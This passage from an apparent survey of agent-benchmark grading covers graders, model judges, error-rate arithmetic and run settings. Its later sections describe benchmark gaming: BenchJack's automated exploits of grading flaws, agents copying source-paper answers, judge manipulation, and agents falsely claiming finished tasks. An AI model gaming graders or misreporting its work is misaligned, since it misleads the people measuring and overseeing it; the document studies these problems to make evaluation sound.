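where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. For Mei Davis, $O$ contains the two possible savings. An agent that returns the bottle and gives her both amounts earns $1 \times (1 \times 1) = 1$. If it makes the same return but never mentions the 41.64 dollars that the exchange would save, it earns $1 \times (1 \times 0) = 0$.

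The second factor often has no effect. Keren and colleagues note that for most tasks the main reward leaves out checks on what the agent said, and they use the database comparison alone. Both of these episodes would pass under that rule. Two τ-bench scores are therefore comparable only if they were computed with the same version of the reward.

### Running tests on the result

When the agent's product is a program or a configured machine, the grader can run tests on it, as Terminal-Bench does. These tests can be too lenient. Suppose the task is to write a function that finds the median of a list, and the tests use the lists 1, 2, 3 and 4, 5, 9. A function that returns the middle item passes both tests, but it gives wrong answers for unsorted lists. Tests can also be too strict. If one of them requires an error message that isn't in the task description, a correct program will fail.

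Adding tests helps only if correct and incorrect programs get different results on them. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a function that should keep positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. A function that always returns zero would pass a thousand tests with random negative inputs. Zhu and colleagues also warn about *flaky* tests, whose results vary between runs on the same program, for instance because they depend on timing.

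### Checking pages and requests

For many web tasks, the grader examines the page where the agent finished or the page it was supposed to change. One WebArena task is to post a question about whether the user needs a car in New York. The grader opens the newest post and checks that its address contains "/f/nyc" and its text contains "a car in NYC", so a post that said "a car in New York City" instead would fail.

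Comparing addresses is just as fragile. If the task is to show desk lamps sorted by price and the reference address ends in "?sort=price", an exact comparison fails an agent whose address ends in "?sort=price&page=1", even though the two pages may be identical. Graders that find text by its position in a page's code can also break when the site changes its layout.

WebArena-Verified avoids some of these problems by checking the requests that the browser sends to the site, but this only works if the agent acts through a browser. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes an agent, Baya, that can create a forum post directly through the site's programming interface. The grader doesn't count the post, even though it exists, because the browser never sent the expected request. Baya's developers had to build a separate grader to compare it fairly with browser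 agents.

### Judgement by a language model

A model judge receives the task and some record of the episode, and decides whether the agent succeeded. It can handle varied wording and live websites, where fixed rules soon go out of date. Its typical weakness is accepting the agent's claim of success. For example, an agent asked to cancel a gym class might click "Cancel", stop at the "Are you sure?" box, and report that it has cancelled the class. A judge given only the agent's actions and messages will probably pass the attempt.

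Lù and colleagues found errors of this sort. In one, the user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent found the right box but never bought it, and the judge wrote that it had. In another, the agent opened the wrong product but said it was the requested one, in the second row and second column, and the judge accepted this.

*An Illusion of Progress* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduces WebJudge, a judge designed to rely less on the agent's account. WebJudge lists the task's requirements, scores each screenshot for relevance and keeps the useful ones. It then decides whether the attempt succeeded from the requirements, the chosen screenshots and the list of actions, without reading the agent's final reply. Earlier judges saw either only the last screenshot, which can miss a crucial step, or too many screenshots at once, and they agreed with people less often as episodes grew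 longer.

### How often judges agree with people

In *AgentRewardBench*, experts labelled 1,302 episodes from four models on five web benchmarks. None of the twelve model judges reached 70% precision, so more than 30% of the episodes each judge passed were failures. The benchmarks' own rule-based graders had a higher precision, 83.8%, but passed only 55.9% of the true successes. On WebArena, GPT-4o's success rate was 42.3% according to the experts, 25.6% according to the rule-based graders and 50.0% according to a GPT-4o judge. The rule-based graders also ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, the reverse of the experts' ranking.

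Xue and colleagues had people label six agents' attempts at the 300 tasks in their benchmark, Online-Mind2Web. WebJudge, using the model o4-mini, agreed with the human labels on 85.7% of attempts, while earlier judges agreed on 67% to 80%.

Raw agreement can flatter a judge. If 90% of episodes fail, a judge that always answers "fail" agrees with people 90% of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

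$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side says "pass". The judge that always says "fail" has $p_o = p_e = 0.9$ and so a kappa of 0. Perfect agreement gives 1. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, surveyed 55 papers on agent evaluation and found that 26 reported no statistic with such a correction.

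In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested several judges on two sets of human labels. Their own Universal Verifier writes a list of success criteria for each task and selects screenshots separately for each criterion. On 106 episodes from Online-Mind2Web, it passed 8% of the true failures, compared with 40% for WebJudge. But it also failed 31% of the true successes, compared with 12% for WebJudge. WebJudge's overall agreement with people was 64% in this test, compared with the 85.7% that Xue and colleagues measured. The two tests used different agents and labellers, and we can't tell which difference mattered more.

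Most newer studies report higher agreement. *Learning to Learn from Multimodal Experience* (2026), *StructAgent* (2026) and *Hippo* (2026) each report a check of the judge used in their web-agent experiments. *WebRetriever* (2026) introduces a judge that also examines the requests web pages send, and *CUA-Universe* (2026) covers agents that use both graphical applications and the command line.

| Study | Judge | Episodes with human labels | Agreement | Kappa |
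|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues | WebJudge with o4-mini | 300 tasks, six agents | 85.7% | – |
| Rosset and colleagues, in-house labels | Universal Verifier | 140 | 81% | 0.64 |
| Rosset and colleagues, outside labels | Universal Verifier | 106 | 88% | 0.58 |
| *Learning to Learn from Multimodal Experience* | WebVoyager judge | 100 | 92–94% | 0.83–0.88 |
| *StructAgent* | Qwen3.5-27B | 150 | 86.0% | – |
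| *WebRetriever* | NavEval with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Three agents on Online-Mind2Web | 97.0% | – |
| *CUA-Universe* | Its own judge | 960 | 97.0% | 0.94 |
| *Hippo* | Its own judge | 194 | 94.3% | 0.89 |

These figures come from different tasks and sampling methods, so they can't be used to rank the judges. *Hippo*, for example, left out the six episodes on which its two annotators disagreed or reached no conclusion, which were probably the hardest to judge. Its agreement also fell to 84.6% on map tasks.

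Human annotators also make mistakes. When Rosset and colleagues showed annotators the verifier's reasoning, the annotators changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure, because they had missed an error the first time. In Gurram's experiment, three annotators agreed closely but had seen only the vague task descriptions. Gurram's program disagreed with their majority on 18 episodes. The correct tool results supported the program in 16 of these and the annotators in none.

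For judging a fine-tuned agent, the important question is what these errors do to a difference between two scores. Let $\alpha$ be the share of true failures that the grader passes, and $\beta$ the share of true successes that it fails. If the true success rate is $p$, the measured rate is

$$m = (1-\beta)\,p + \alpha\,(1-p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad m_1 - m_2 = (1 - \alpha - \beta)(p_1 - p_2)$$

for two agents with the same error rates. With WebJudge's rates in the 106-episode test, a true loss of 10 points would appear as a loss of 4.8. With the Universal Verifier's rates, it would appear as 6.1.

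The error rates may also differ between agents. In the study by Xue and colleagues, WebJudge with o4-mini scored SeeAct 0.7 points below the human figure, but its score for Claude Computer Use 3.7 was nine points below. Gurram's altered tool calls, described earlier, raised the error rate by 22 points, but a panel of three model judges detected a rise of only 2.5 points on the same pairs of episodes. Judges don't always distort a comparison this badly. *Learning to Learn from Multimodal Experience* reports that a memory system improved results on web tasks by 15.52 points when scored by a judge and 15.53 when scored by people. It is safest to have people check a sample of episodes from both agents without knowing which agent produced each one.

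### Partial credit, milestones and correct steps

An all-or-nothing score treats an agent that never found the right page like one that forgot to press "Save". Milestones distinguish them. Gan and colleagues split each task into $m$ conditions that a reviewer could verify, and defined progress after step $t$ as

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} z_k(t),$$

where $z_k(t)$ is 1 if condition $k$ holds at that point. Progress can fall, for instance when an agent overwrites a correct entry. They examined 40 episodes in which GPT-5.5 ran out of actions. On average, its best progress in these was 56.2%, and in eight of them it reached at least 80%. All 40 were failures.

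Milestones need evidence from the environment, because an agent's own report can be wrong. In seven of GPT-5.5's 102 failed episodes in the same setting, the agent claimed to have completed 100% of the task.

Graders who give partial credit must also decide how to score an agent that fails for reasons outside its control. Rosset and colleagues give each episode two scores. The process score is the share of available points that the agent earned for good execution, and the outcome score is a yes or no on whether the user got what they wanted. An agent that finds the right product but reaches a login page without a password can earn full process credit and still fail on outcome. On one web benchmark, GPT-5 succeeded in 63.5% of episodes by process and 39.9% by outcome.

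Per-step correctness is easier to compute when a reference trajectory exists, since a program can compare each of the agent's actions with the recorded one. Like the older benchmarks mentioned earlier, it fails a correct solution that uses different actions. It can also make an agent seem much more dependable than it is, because errors accumulate over a task. An agent that must get ten steps right, and gets each one right 95% of the time independently of the others, will finish

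$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

of its tasks. If fine-tuning lowers the rate of correct steps from 99% to 97%, few people would worry, but the share of ten-step tasks completed falls from 90% to 74%.

Partial credit is useful for finding where an agent goes wrong, and for comparing weak agents that complete too few tasks to be compared by success rate. It shouldn't replace the success rate in deciding whether an agent still does its job. An agent that finds a customer's order and checks the policy but never issues the refund has failed the task, even if it reached three of four milestones.

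### Impossible tasks

Some tasks have no solution, and the right response is to say so. WebArena includes a request for the contact number of a shop whose site doesn't list one. The correct answer is "N/A" or an equivalent.

Impossible tasks test whether an agent makes things up, but they can also reward an agent for giving up. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-4 to stop if it believed a task was impossible, it recognised 77.78% of the impossible tasks but also declared 54.9% of the feasible ones impossible. Without that instruction, it recognised only 44.44% of the impossible tasks, but its overall success rate rose from 11.70% to 14.41%. The published rates imply that only about 4% of WebArena's tasks are impossible, so the overall rate depends mostly on the feasible ones.

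Zhu and colleagues found that in 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its shop tasks, the user requests something the agent must refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The grader passes the agent on these tasks if the database stays unchanged, so an agent that does nothing passes them.

A combined score can hide damage from fine-tuning. Of the 50 airline tasks, 19 call for a refusal and 31 for action. Suppose an agent passes 12 of the 19 and 18 of the 31, for a total score of 60%. After fine-tuning, it refuses far too readily and passes 18 of the 19 but only 12 of the 31. Its score is still 60%, though it completes a third fewer of the tasks that call for action. Reporting the two groups separately would reveal the change. A grader can also require an explicit refusal with the correct reason, so that silence no longer counts as success.

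### Timeouts, malformed actions and outages

Episodes that reach a time or step limit normally count as failures, which affects some agents more than others. On one benchmark in the study by Rosset and colleagues, 17.0% of episodes by Fara-7B, a small web agent, did not end properly, compared with 7.7% for GPT-5.

Malformed actions are harder to classify, because the fault may lie in the agent or in how the scaffold parses its output. Gan and colleagues attributed 9 of the 102 GPT-5.5 failures mainly to invalid actions. In one episode, the agent had worked out a driving time by its fourth step but then wrote its final action in the wrong format several times, and the log recorded an error. This is a real failure if the deployed agent will use the same scaffold, but it isn't good evidence that the agent can't read a map.

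If an episode fails because of an outage the agent didn't cause, such as a website being down or an error from the model's provider, it contains no information about the agent, and the tester should run it again or leave it out. Gurram excludes such errors but counts an agent's own invalid tool calls as failures.

The choice of which episodes to count can shift a success rate by several points. Suppose that 60 of 100 episodes pass, 25 fail in the ordinary way, 10 end in malformed actions and 5 end in server outages. Leaving out the outages gives a success rate of 60 out of 95, or 63.2%. Leaving out the malformed actions as well gives 60 out of 85, or 70.6%. If fine-tuning has damaged the agent's ability to write valid tool calls, leaving out malformed actions removes the episodes that show the damage.

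## Testing the benchmark before trusting it

A wrong verdict can come from the task, the tools or the test setup as well as from the grader. Zhu and colleagues therefore pair outcome validity with *task validity*, which holds when an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability the designers want to test. A task lacks this validity if a wrong reference answer makes capable agents fail or a shortcut lets incapable agents pass.

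To make the two definitions usable, Zhu and colleagues published the Agentic Benchmark Checklist in July 2025. They studied 17 agent benchmarks from among those used by eight large AI companies between January 2024 and March 2025. The checklist combines good practice from those benchmarks, faults that other researchers had reported and the team's own experience. It has ten items on task validity, thirteen on reporting, and a set on outcome validity that depends on the benchmark's grading method. The team then scored ten open benchmarks, giving one point for each item satisfied, and ran experiments to measure how much the faults mattered.

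Seven of the ten benchmarks had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten fell short in reporting. Some flaws inflated scores and others lowered them. On KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, narrow tests overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 points. In the web-browser part of OSWorld, 13 of 46 tasks had broken because live websites had changed, which lowered a leading agent's score by 28 points.

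Good reporting lets readers allow for such flaws. BIRD tests whether models can turn English questions into database queries. A check of 500 of its tasks found that 11.65% of the reference queries were wrong. When Zhu and colleagues allowed for errors at that rate, they found that the top method, with a reported score of 74.9%, could have ranked anywhere from first to thirteenth.

The checklist is weak in that an assessor can fill in much of it from a benchmark's documentation. The project's website, *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, gives τ-bench 100% for task validity, partly because the τ-bench paper describes a manual check of the reference solutions. Later reviewers found that many of those solutions were wrong. It is safer to run the checks below, starting with the two that take the least effort.

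### A reference solution that must pass

A reference solution is a list of actions that completes a task. The tester replays it through the same tools and grader that the agent will use. If the replay fails, there is a fault in the environment, the tools, the grader or the solution itself, and we can't learn anything from an agent's failure on that task. A replay would have caught the broken OSWorld tasks. But neither OSWorld nor WebArena came with a program that could solve every task, so testers of those benchmarks have to write solutions themselves or do some tasks by hand.

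When a task's reference solution passes the grader, this is weak evidence that the task is correct if the grader's target comes from that same solution. τ-bench gets its reference database by running the reference actions, so replaying them will produce a match even if they are wrong. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples. In a shop task, the policy allows a customer to exchange an item only for a different version of the product, but the reference solution exchanges an item for itself. In an airline task, the reference solution gives a customer a 150-dollar certificate for a delay, but the policy allows this only after a change or cancellation, and the customer wanted neither. An agent that followed the policy would fail both tasks.

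Princeton HAL, a university project that publishes agent leaderboards, counts 24 of the 50 original airline tasks as faulty on its page *Benchmark*, and its cleaned version of the set keeps only the other 26. The faults include wrong passenger details, cancellations that the airline's policy forbids, vague instructions, and requests about dates that had already passed. To catch errors like these, someone has to work out the right outcome from the policy before looking at the reference solution.

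Cuadron and colleagues have since corrected some of these problems in τ-Bench Verified, which repairs the airline and shop tasks. Sierra then used their analysis to make more than 75 fixes for 𝜏³-Bench, according to the *tau2 bench* README. The fixes removed wrong reference actions, clarified instructions and dropped impossible constraints. Scores from before and after these repairs aren't comparable, so a fine-tuned agent and the agent it is compared with need to be tested on the same version of the tasks.

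### An agent that does nothing and must fail

The opposite check uses an agent that ends every episode without calling a tool or writing a reply. It should score zero. When Zhu and colleagues tried this on τ-bench, the agent passed the refusal tasks described earlier, and so scored 38% on the airline tasks, compared with 35% for a GPT-4o agent, and 6% on the shop tasks. Another trivial agent, which exploited the substring check by answering indiscriminately, scored 40% on the airline tasks and 9.6% on the shop tasks.

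If training damaged an agent so badly that it stopped changing records, its airline score could therefore rise from 35% to 38%. This is another reason to report the refusal tasks separately.

An agent that does nothing passes 4.4% of WebArena tasks, because the model judge accepts an empty reply when the correct answer is "N/A". Zhu and colleagues estimate that this and other grading faults raise WebArena scores by 1.4% to 5.2%. In one task, a user asks how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The judge accepted an agent's answer of 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, which adds up to 53 minutes, although the reference answer is 63. ServiceNow's WebArena-Verified now requires a structured final answer, which an agent that does nothing never supplies.

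### Episodes that look wrong

Testing with a do-nothing agent reveals only the faults that an agent can benefit from without any skill. The next step is to run real agents on some of the tasks and read the episodes with surprising results, such as those where every agent fails an easy task or one agent passes a hard task in two steps.

Zhu and colleagues found a fault this way in CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can break into vulnerable web applications. Agents succeeded suspiciously often at one type of attack because they could trigger the grader's success signal without carrying out the attack. Fixing this lowered success rates by 10%. Another check accepted evidence of an attempted attack even if the attack had failed, which inflated scores by 32.5%.

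In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had three experts review 496 episodes from four benchmarks, including τ²-bench's shop tasks. The review was slow, taking 89 hours in total, or about 11 minutes per episode. The experts disagreed with the official verdict on 92 episodes (18.5%). Some graders had failed agents for reaching a correct result by an unexpected route, and some model judges had described unfinished work as complete.

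The same study found that a model judge can also be inconsistent. On LiveMCPBench, 23 evaluations of the same setup gave scores from 57.9% to 76.8%. Before using a judge, a tester should have it grade the same saved episodes several times. If its scores vary by several points, the tester could easily miss a fine-tuned agent's loss of a few points.

Agents sometimes fail a conversation task because the simulated customer made a mistake. Caban cites an experiment in which changing the model that played the customer shifted agents' success rates on τ-bench's shop tasks by up to nine points. The simulated customers were also more polite than real people and asked more questions. When a failure is unexpected, it is worth checking whether the customer gave the agent the right information.

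### Tools that do what they say

A tool can report that it has cancelled an order without cancelling it. The grader may then fail the agent because of the tool's fault, or pass it even though the order was never cancelled. Repeating the test doesn't correct the error, because the same fault occurs every time.

The tools that change records deserve the most attention. Cuadron and colleagues compared agents' actions with the reference solutions and counted the extra and missing ones. For Claude Sonnet 4 on airline tasks, each extra or missing action that changed a record was associated with a 96% drop in the odds of success, compared with 19% for each extra or missing lookup.

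In *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (September 2026), Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang audited 34 such tools from four benchmarks. For most tools, they turned the description the agent sees into testable claims about when the tool should refuse to act, what it should change, and which arguments should affect the result. A program then started a fresh environment, recorded its state, called the tool, and recorded the state again. It tried calls that should succeed, calls the tool should refuse, and calls that differed in only one argument.

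The audit confirmed seven defective tools and one flaw in a grader. τ²-bench's tool for adding mobile data is supposed to check that the phone line is active, but the check had been disabled. During the audit, the tool added 40 GB to a suspended line and billed the customer $80. The airline's cancellation tool never makes cancelled seats available again. AgentDojo's car-rental tool doesn't store the rental's end time, though its confirmation message repeats the end time the agent requested.

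The most serious case is MedAgentBench, which simulates a hospital's patient records. Its tool reports every change to a record as successful but saves none of them. The designers explained this simplification in their paper but didn't tell the agent. The grader also treats the success message as evidence that the agent made the change. The published success rates on these tasks, which range from 0% to 71.33% across 12 models, therefore show how often a model sent the right request, but not whether it would notice that a change had failed.

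Bellibatlu and colleagues then checked all 25 of the tools that change records in AgentDojo, and at least five didn't match their descriptions. The true number may be higher, because their program detected only 11 of the 51 defects they planted in real tools. It also wrongly flagged two of five harmless cases they had designed to look like defects. A tester can use such a program to find suspicious tools but still has to read the code.

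It is hard to tell how much these defects affect scores. τ²-bench's full set of 2,285 generated telecom tasks includes 1,135 whose graders read data that the faulty refuelling tool could have altered. None of the reference solutions refuels an inactive line, which is what triggers the fault, so Bellibatlu and colleagues wrote 1,120 action sequences that suspend a line, refuel it and resume it. The grader passed every sequence with the faulty tool and failed every one with a repaired tool. So the grader can't detect the defect when it occurs, but we don't know how often real agents run into it. The researchers reported their findings to the maintainers of three of the four benchmarks in September 2026; the fourth doesn't accept outside reports.

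### Answers and graders out of reach

An agent that can find the answers or interfere with grading can score well without doing the tasks. Wang and colleagues reviewed known incidents and sorted the underlying flaws into eight classes:

| Class of flaw | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Poor isolation | The agent and the grader share an environment, so the agent's changes can affect grading |
| Exposed answers | The agent can reach the reference solution during the test |
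| Untrusted code | The grader runs code or commands that the agent wrote |
| Judge manipulation | Text from the agent can sway a model judge |
| Weak string matching | A wrong answer can contain the expected text |
| Gaps in grading logic | The agent can earn full marks by meeting an easier condition than the task |
| Untrusted results | The grader believes test output that the agent could have altered |
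| Excessive permissions | The agent has more access than the task requires |

BenchJack, a system published in May 2026, uses a coding agent to search benchmarks for flaws that let an agent score well without doing the tasks. It studies how a benchmark runs and grades episodes, lists possible flaws, and then builds an attack to get the highest score. The attack must go through the official test procedure and use only the information and actions available to an ordinary agent.

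Wang and colleagues tried BenchJack on ten benchmarks, including WebArena, AgentBench, OSWorld and Terminal-Bench. It found 219 flaws, most of which affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark. On nine of the ten benchmarks, its attacks achieved near-perfect scores without solving any tasks. The exception was AgentBench, where the attack still worked on all the database tasks.

They also tested whether these flaws could be repaired. After a second coding agent patched each benchmark, the original attack almost always failed. But when BenchJack could look for a new attack, only four of the benchmarks were less than half as vulnerable as before. SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, and Terminal-Bench remained highly vulnerable.

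Repeated repair worked better on benchmarks with a sounder design. After three rounds of attack and repair, the share of vulnerable tasks was below 10% on AgentBench and SWE-bench Pro and zero on WebArena and OSWorld. Some of the other benchmarks run the agent and the grader in the same process, and no small patch can separate them. A result of zero means only that BenchJack found no further attack, and a stronger system might find one. WebArena users would also need to check whether their copy includes the patches.

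When setting up a benchmark, testers can avoid many of these problems by keeping the reference answers off the agent's machine, grading on a separate machine after the agent has stopped, and blocking internet access that the task doesn't require.

### Whether an agent used a flaw

A flaw that an agent could exploit isn't evidence that any particular score is inflated, so someone has to check what the agent did. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) introduced HackDetect, which examines recorded runs. It marks a run as misleading only if the benchmark exposed a shortcut and the resulting score overstated the agent's ability, usually because the agent used the shortcut and received credit for it. If an agent opens a file containing the answers but uses nothing from it, HackDetect doesn't mark the run as misleading. But a score can be misleading even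 if the agent wasn't looking for a shortcut, because the grader may give credit for invalid work.

A model judge, GPT-5.5, looks for these links in the run's records, and HackDetect then checks that the evidence it cites exists. If there is a fair comparison, such as the same task with the shortcut removed, Shao and colleagues calculate the *Mislead gap*:

$$G = S_{\text{exploit}} - S_{\text{intended}},$$

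where $S_{\text{exploit}}$ is the score with the shortcut and $S_{\text{intended}}$ is the score without it.

HackDetect audited 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks, most of them by Claude Opus 4.8. On Frontier Science, a set of research problems, 67.0% of runs had misleading scores or similar faults, usually because the agent had found the source paper and copied its solution. The share was 66.7% on AutoLab and at most 21.7% on every other benchmark, and five groups of runs had no such faults. On Terminal-Bench, HackDetect found problems in only four of 52 runs, even though the researchers had picked those runs because they looked suspicious. BenchJack could get a near-perfect score on the same benchmark. These results are compatible because BenchJack was looking for an attack, while the agents in the audited runs were mostly just doing the tasks.

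HackDetect probably undercounts copying. In 53 hand-labelled Frontier Science runs, it caught 29 of 38 cases of copying and wrongly flagged two of 12 honest solutions. Its precision was 0.94 and its recall 0.76.

Shao and colleagues could calculate the gap for five cases, and it ranged from 0.447 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest gap came from a grader that gave full marks to an empty submission. The smallest came from Frontier Science, where runs that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850 and the others averaged 0.403. The inflation can therefore be severe, but five cases are too few to estimate how large it usually is.

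For a fine-tuned agent, the runs from before and after training both need an audit for shortcuts. The comparison may still be informative if both versions use a shortcut equally often, but if training taught the agent to use it more, some or all of the apparent improvement is false.

### What grader errors do to a comparison

The formula given earlier for model judges applies to any grader, and here it is easier to use with pass rates than with error rates. Let $s$ be the share of tasks that an agent truly completes, and suppose the grader passes a completed task with probability $a$ and an uncompleted one with probability $b$. The expected success rate is then

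$$r = sa + (1-s)b = b + (a-b)s.$$

The two easiest checks estimate $a$ and $b$. A correct reference solution has $s = 1$, so its pass rate estimates $a$. The do-nothing agent has $s = 0$ on tasks that require action, so its pass rate on those tasks estimates $b$. Both estimates are rough because real agents succeed and fail in many other ways.

As before, equal grader error rates shrink the measured difference between two agents, here to $a - b$ times its true size. With $a = 0.95$ and $b = 0.10$, a true loss of 10 points is measured as 8.5 points. The review by Vaghasiya and colleagues suggests that the shrinkage can be worse. If half of the episodes they reviewed were true successes, a disagreement rate of 18.5% would imply $a - b = 0.63$, and the same loss would be measured as 6.3 points.

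Dividing the measured difference by $a - b$ undoes the shrinkage on average, but it magnifies the random noise by the same factor.

Faulty tasks shrink the measured difference further. If a share $f$ of the tasks gives the same result whatever the agent's ability, the difference is also multiplied by $1 - f$. In the worst case, all 24 faulty airline tasks would behave this way, and a loss of 10 points on the other 26 would show up as 5.2 points overall, or 4.4 with the grader errors above. Caban proposes a similar multiplication as a rule of thumb. If 30% of the valid signal is lost in the tasks, 20% in the simulated users and 25% in the judging, 42% is left.

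All of this assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same, and fine-tuning can change both. Write $s_0$, $a_0$ and $b_0$ for the agent before training and $s_1$, $a_1$ and $b_1$ for the agent after it. The change in the expected success rate is

$$r_1 - r_0 = (a_0-b_0)(s_1-s_0) + s_1(a_1-a_0) + (1-s_1)(b_1-b_0).$$

The first term is the true change in ability, shrunk as before. The other two come from changes in how the grader treats the agent's work, and nothing makes them cancel. In the table, an agent starts with a true success rate of 60%, and training changes it in one of three ways:

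| | True success rate $s$ | $a$ | $b$ | Measured rate $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 0.95 | 0.10 | 61% |
| Ability falls, grading unchanged | 50% | 0.95 | 0.10 | 52.5% |
| Ability falls, more failures pass | 50% | 0.95 | 0.27 | 61% |
| Ability unchanged, more successes fail | 60% | 0.85 | 0.10 | 55% |

In the third row, a true loss of 10 points does not show up in the measured result. In the last row, the agent is as capable as before but seems to have lost 6 points. This might happen if it learned to answer in full sentences and the grader required an exact match.

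Reinforcement learning against the grader makes the case in the third row more likely, because it can raise the measured rate by making the agent's failures look more like successes.

Imitation can have a similar effect if the developer uses the grader to choose the training data. Suppose a teacher model completes 20% of its attempts, and the developer keeps every attempt that the grader passes. If the grader passes 95% of successes ($a = 0.95$) and 10% of failures ($b = 0.10$), the developer keeps successes equal to 19% of all attempts and failures equal to 8%. About 30% of the kept trajectories would be failures, and the student would learn to imitate them.

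The best protection is to test the agent with a different grader from the one used to train it, and to have people check both versions, as recommended earlier. In the example where the success rate stayed the same despite the loss, about 93% of the passes were real before training and 78% after it. Checking a hundred passes from each version would probably reveal that change.

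## Running the benchmark and reporting the rate

A benchmark with sound tasks and an accurate grader can still give the same agent different scores. Some of the variation comes from settings the tester chooses, such as a memory limit or the model that plays the customer, and the rest comes from chance. Variation from either source can be larger than the drop in score a developer hopes to detect after fine-tuning.

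### Model, scaffold and prompt

A model's name doesn't always identify its weights. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) report in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that some providers replace the weights behind a name without notice. They found this through their work on Princeton HAL, which by then covered 21,730 episodes with nine models on nine benchmarks. Services that resell access to many models may also supply copies with different *quantisation*, which is how coarsely the weights are rounded to save memory. A developer who fine-tunes an open model can avoid these problems by recording the exact weight file and its precision, and running the original and fine-tuned versions on the same machines.

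Changing the scaffold can change how models rank. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three open models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, using two scaffolds and two temperature settings, with ten runs of each combination, for 60,000 episodes. With a minimal scaffold, Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the tasks and DeepSWE-preview 31.4%. With R2E-Gym, a richer scaffold, they were nearly level at 34.9% and 34.4%. DeepSWE-preview had been trained on R2E-Gym, so a test that used only that scaffold would have made it look better than it is. A fine-tuned agent should be tested in the scaffold it will be deployed with.

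Small instructions can also affect results. AssistantBench, a set of web tasks, includes an instruction not to guess. Kapoor and colleagues found that this instruction made some models, including Claude Opus 4.1, withhold correct answers they already had. The team also discarded its results for a τ-bench scaffold that put worked examples in the prompt, because benchmark data had leaked into the scaffold.

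### Temperature and reasoning effort

*Temperature* controls how randomly a model chooses each next token (a word or part of a word). At temperature 0, the model should always choose the most likely token. In the minimal scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature of 1.0 and 20.4% at 0. Devstral-2 scored about the same at 0.2 and 0.

Temperature 0 doesn't make runs identical, because rounding errors and the way a server groups requests can still change the output. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs of Qwen3-32B that matched for 93 tokens, until one planned to search for a piece of code and the other to check the source. The first looked in a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole folder and solved the task.

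*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. Suppose a model's chances of passing different tasks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and temperature 0 turns each chance into a certain pass or a certain fail. Repeated runs then agree, but the variance between tasks triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, and extra runs cannot reduce it.

Some models also have a setting for how much they reason before acting. In most of the comparisons by Kapoor and colleagues, more reasoning lowered accuracy, so testers can't assume that the highest setting is best. They also can't always control the setting, because some commercial scaffolds set or adjust the effort automatically, according to Epoch AI's *Terminal Bench* page. In that case, the best testers can do is report the scaffold's version.

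### Machines, limits and benchmark versions

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* measures how computing resources affect an agent's success rate. The company ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the same Claude model and scaffold under six resource settings. The strictest setting gave each container exactly the memory and processing power that the benchmark recommends, and the system killed any container that exceeded those limits, even for a moment. The loosest setting had no cap. The success rate was 6 points higher with no cap than under the strictest setting, and the share of tasks that failed through infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5%.

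Allowing up to three times the recommended resources cut infrastructure errors to 2.1% but didn't clearly change the success rate, because most of the episodes that avoided an error would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, success rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6, so agents were solving tasks that they couldn't solve under the tighter limits. In one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large set of Python packages, which exhausts the memory under tight limits, while others write the calculation themselves and need very little.

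An agent that learned during fine-tuning to install large packages could therefore score lower on a small machine but not on a large one. Anthropic recommends reporting both each container's guaranteed resources and the level at which the system kills it. It also suggests distrusting gaps under 3 points between agents unless the setups match. On SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory, five times the baseline memory raised scores by only 1.54 points.

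Time limits need the same care. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to set the limits for version 4.0 and now give every task eight hours, which frontier models rarely or never use up. Claude Sonnet 5 still ran into limits on some tasks. It used 21.6 billion tokens over the whole test, while Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion.

Version 4.0 also has a numbering system that other benchmarks could copy. When the first number changes, the tasks or the agent's environment have changed, so agents need to be run again. When the second changes, regrading the saved episodes is enough. When the third changes, old results remain valid. Changes to tasks can be large. The Terminal-Bench (2026) notes on version 2.1 list 28 altered tasks, and some tasks that no agent had solved before became solvable.

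Testers should also report how many tasks they ran. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* notes that OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, because of infrastructure problems. If an agent passed 70% of 477 tasks, its score on all 500 could be from 66.8% to 71.4%.

### The simulated customer

On τ-bench and its successors, the model that plays the customer can affect the success rate more than the machine does. The nine-point shift on shop tasks mentioned earlier comes from *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), in which a GPT-4o agent averaged 67.0% over three runs with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

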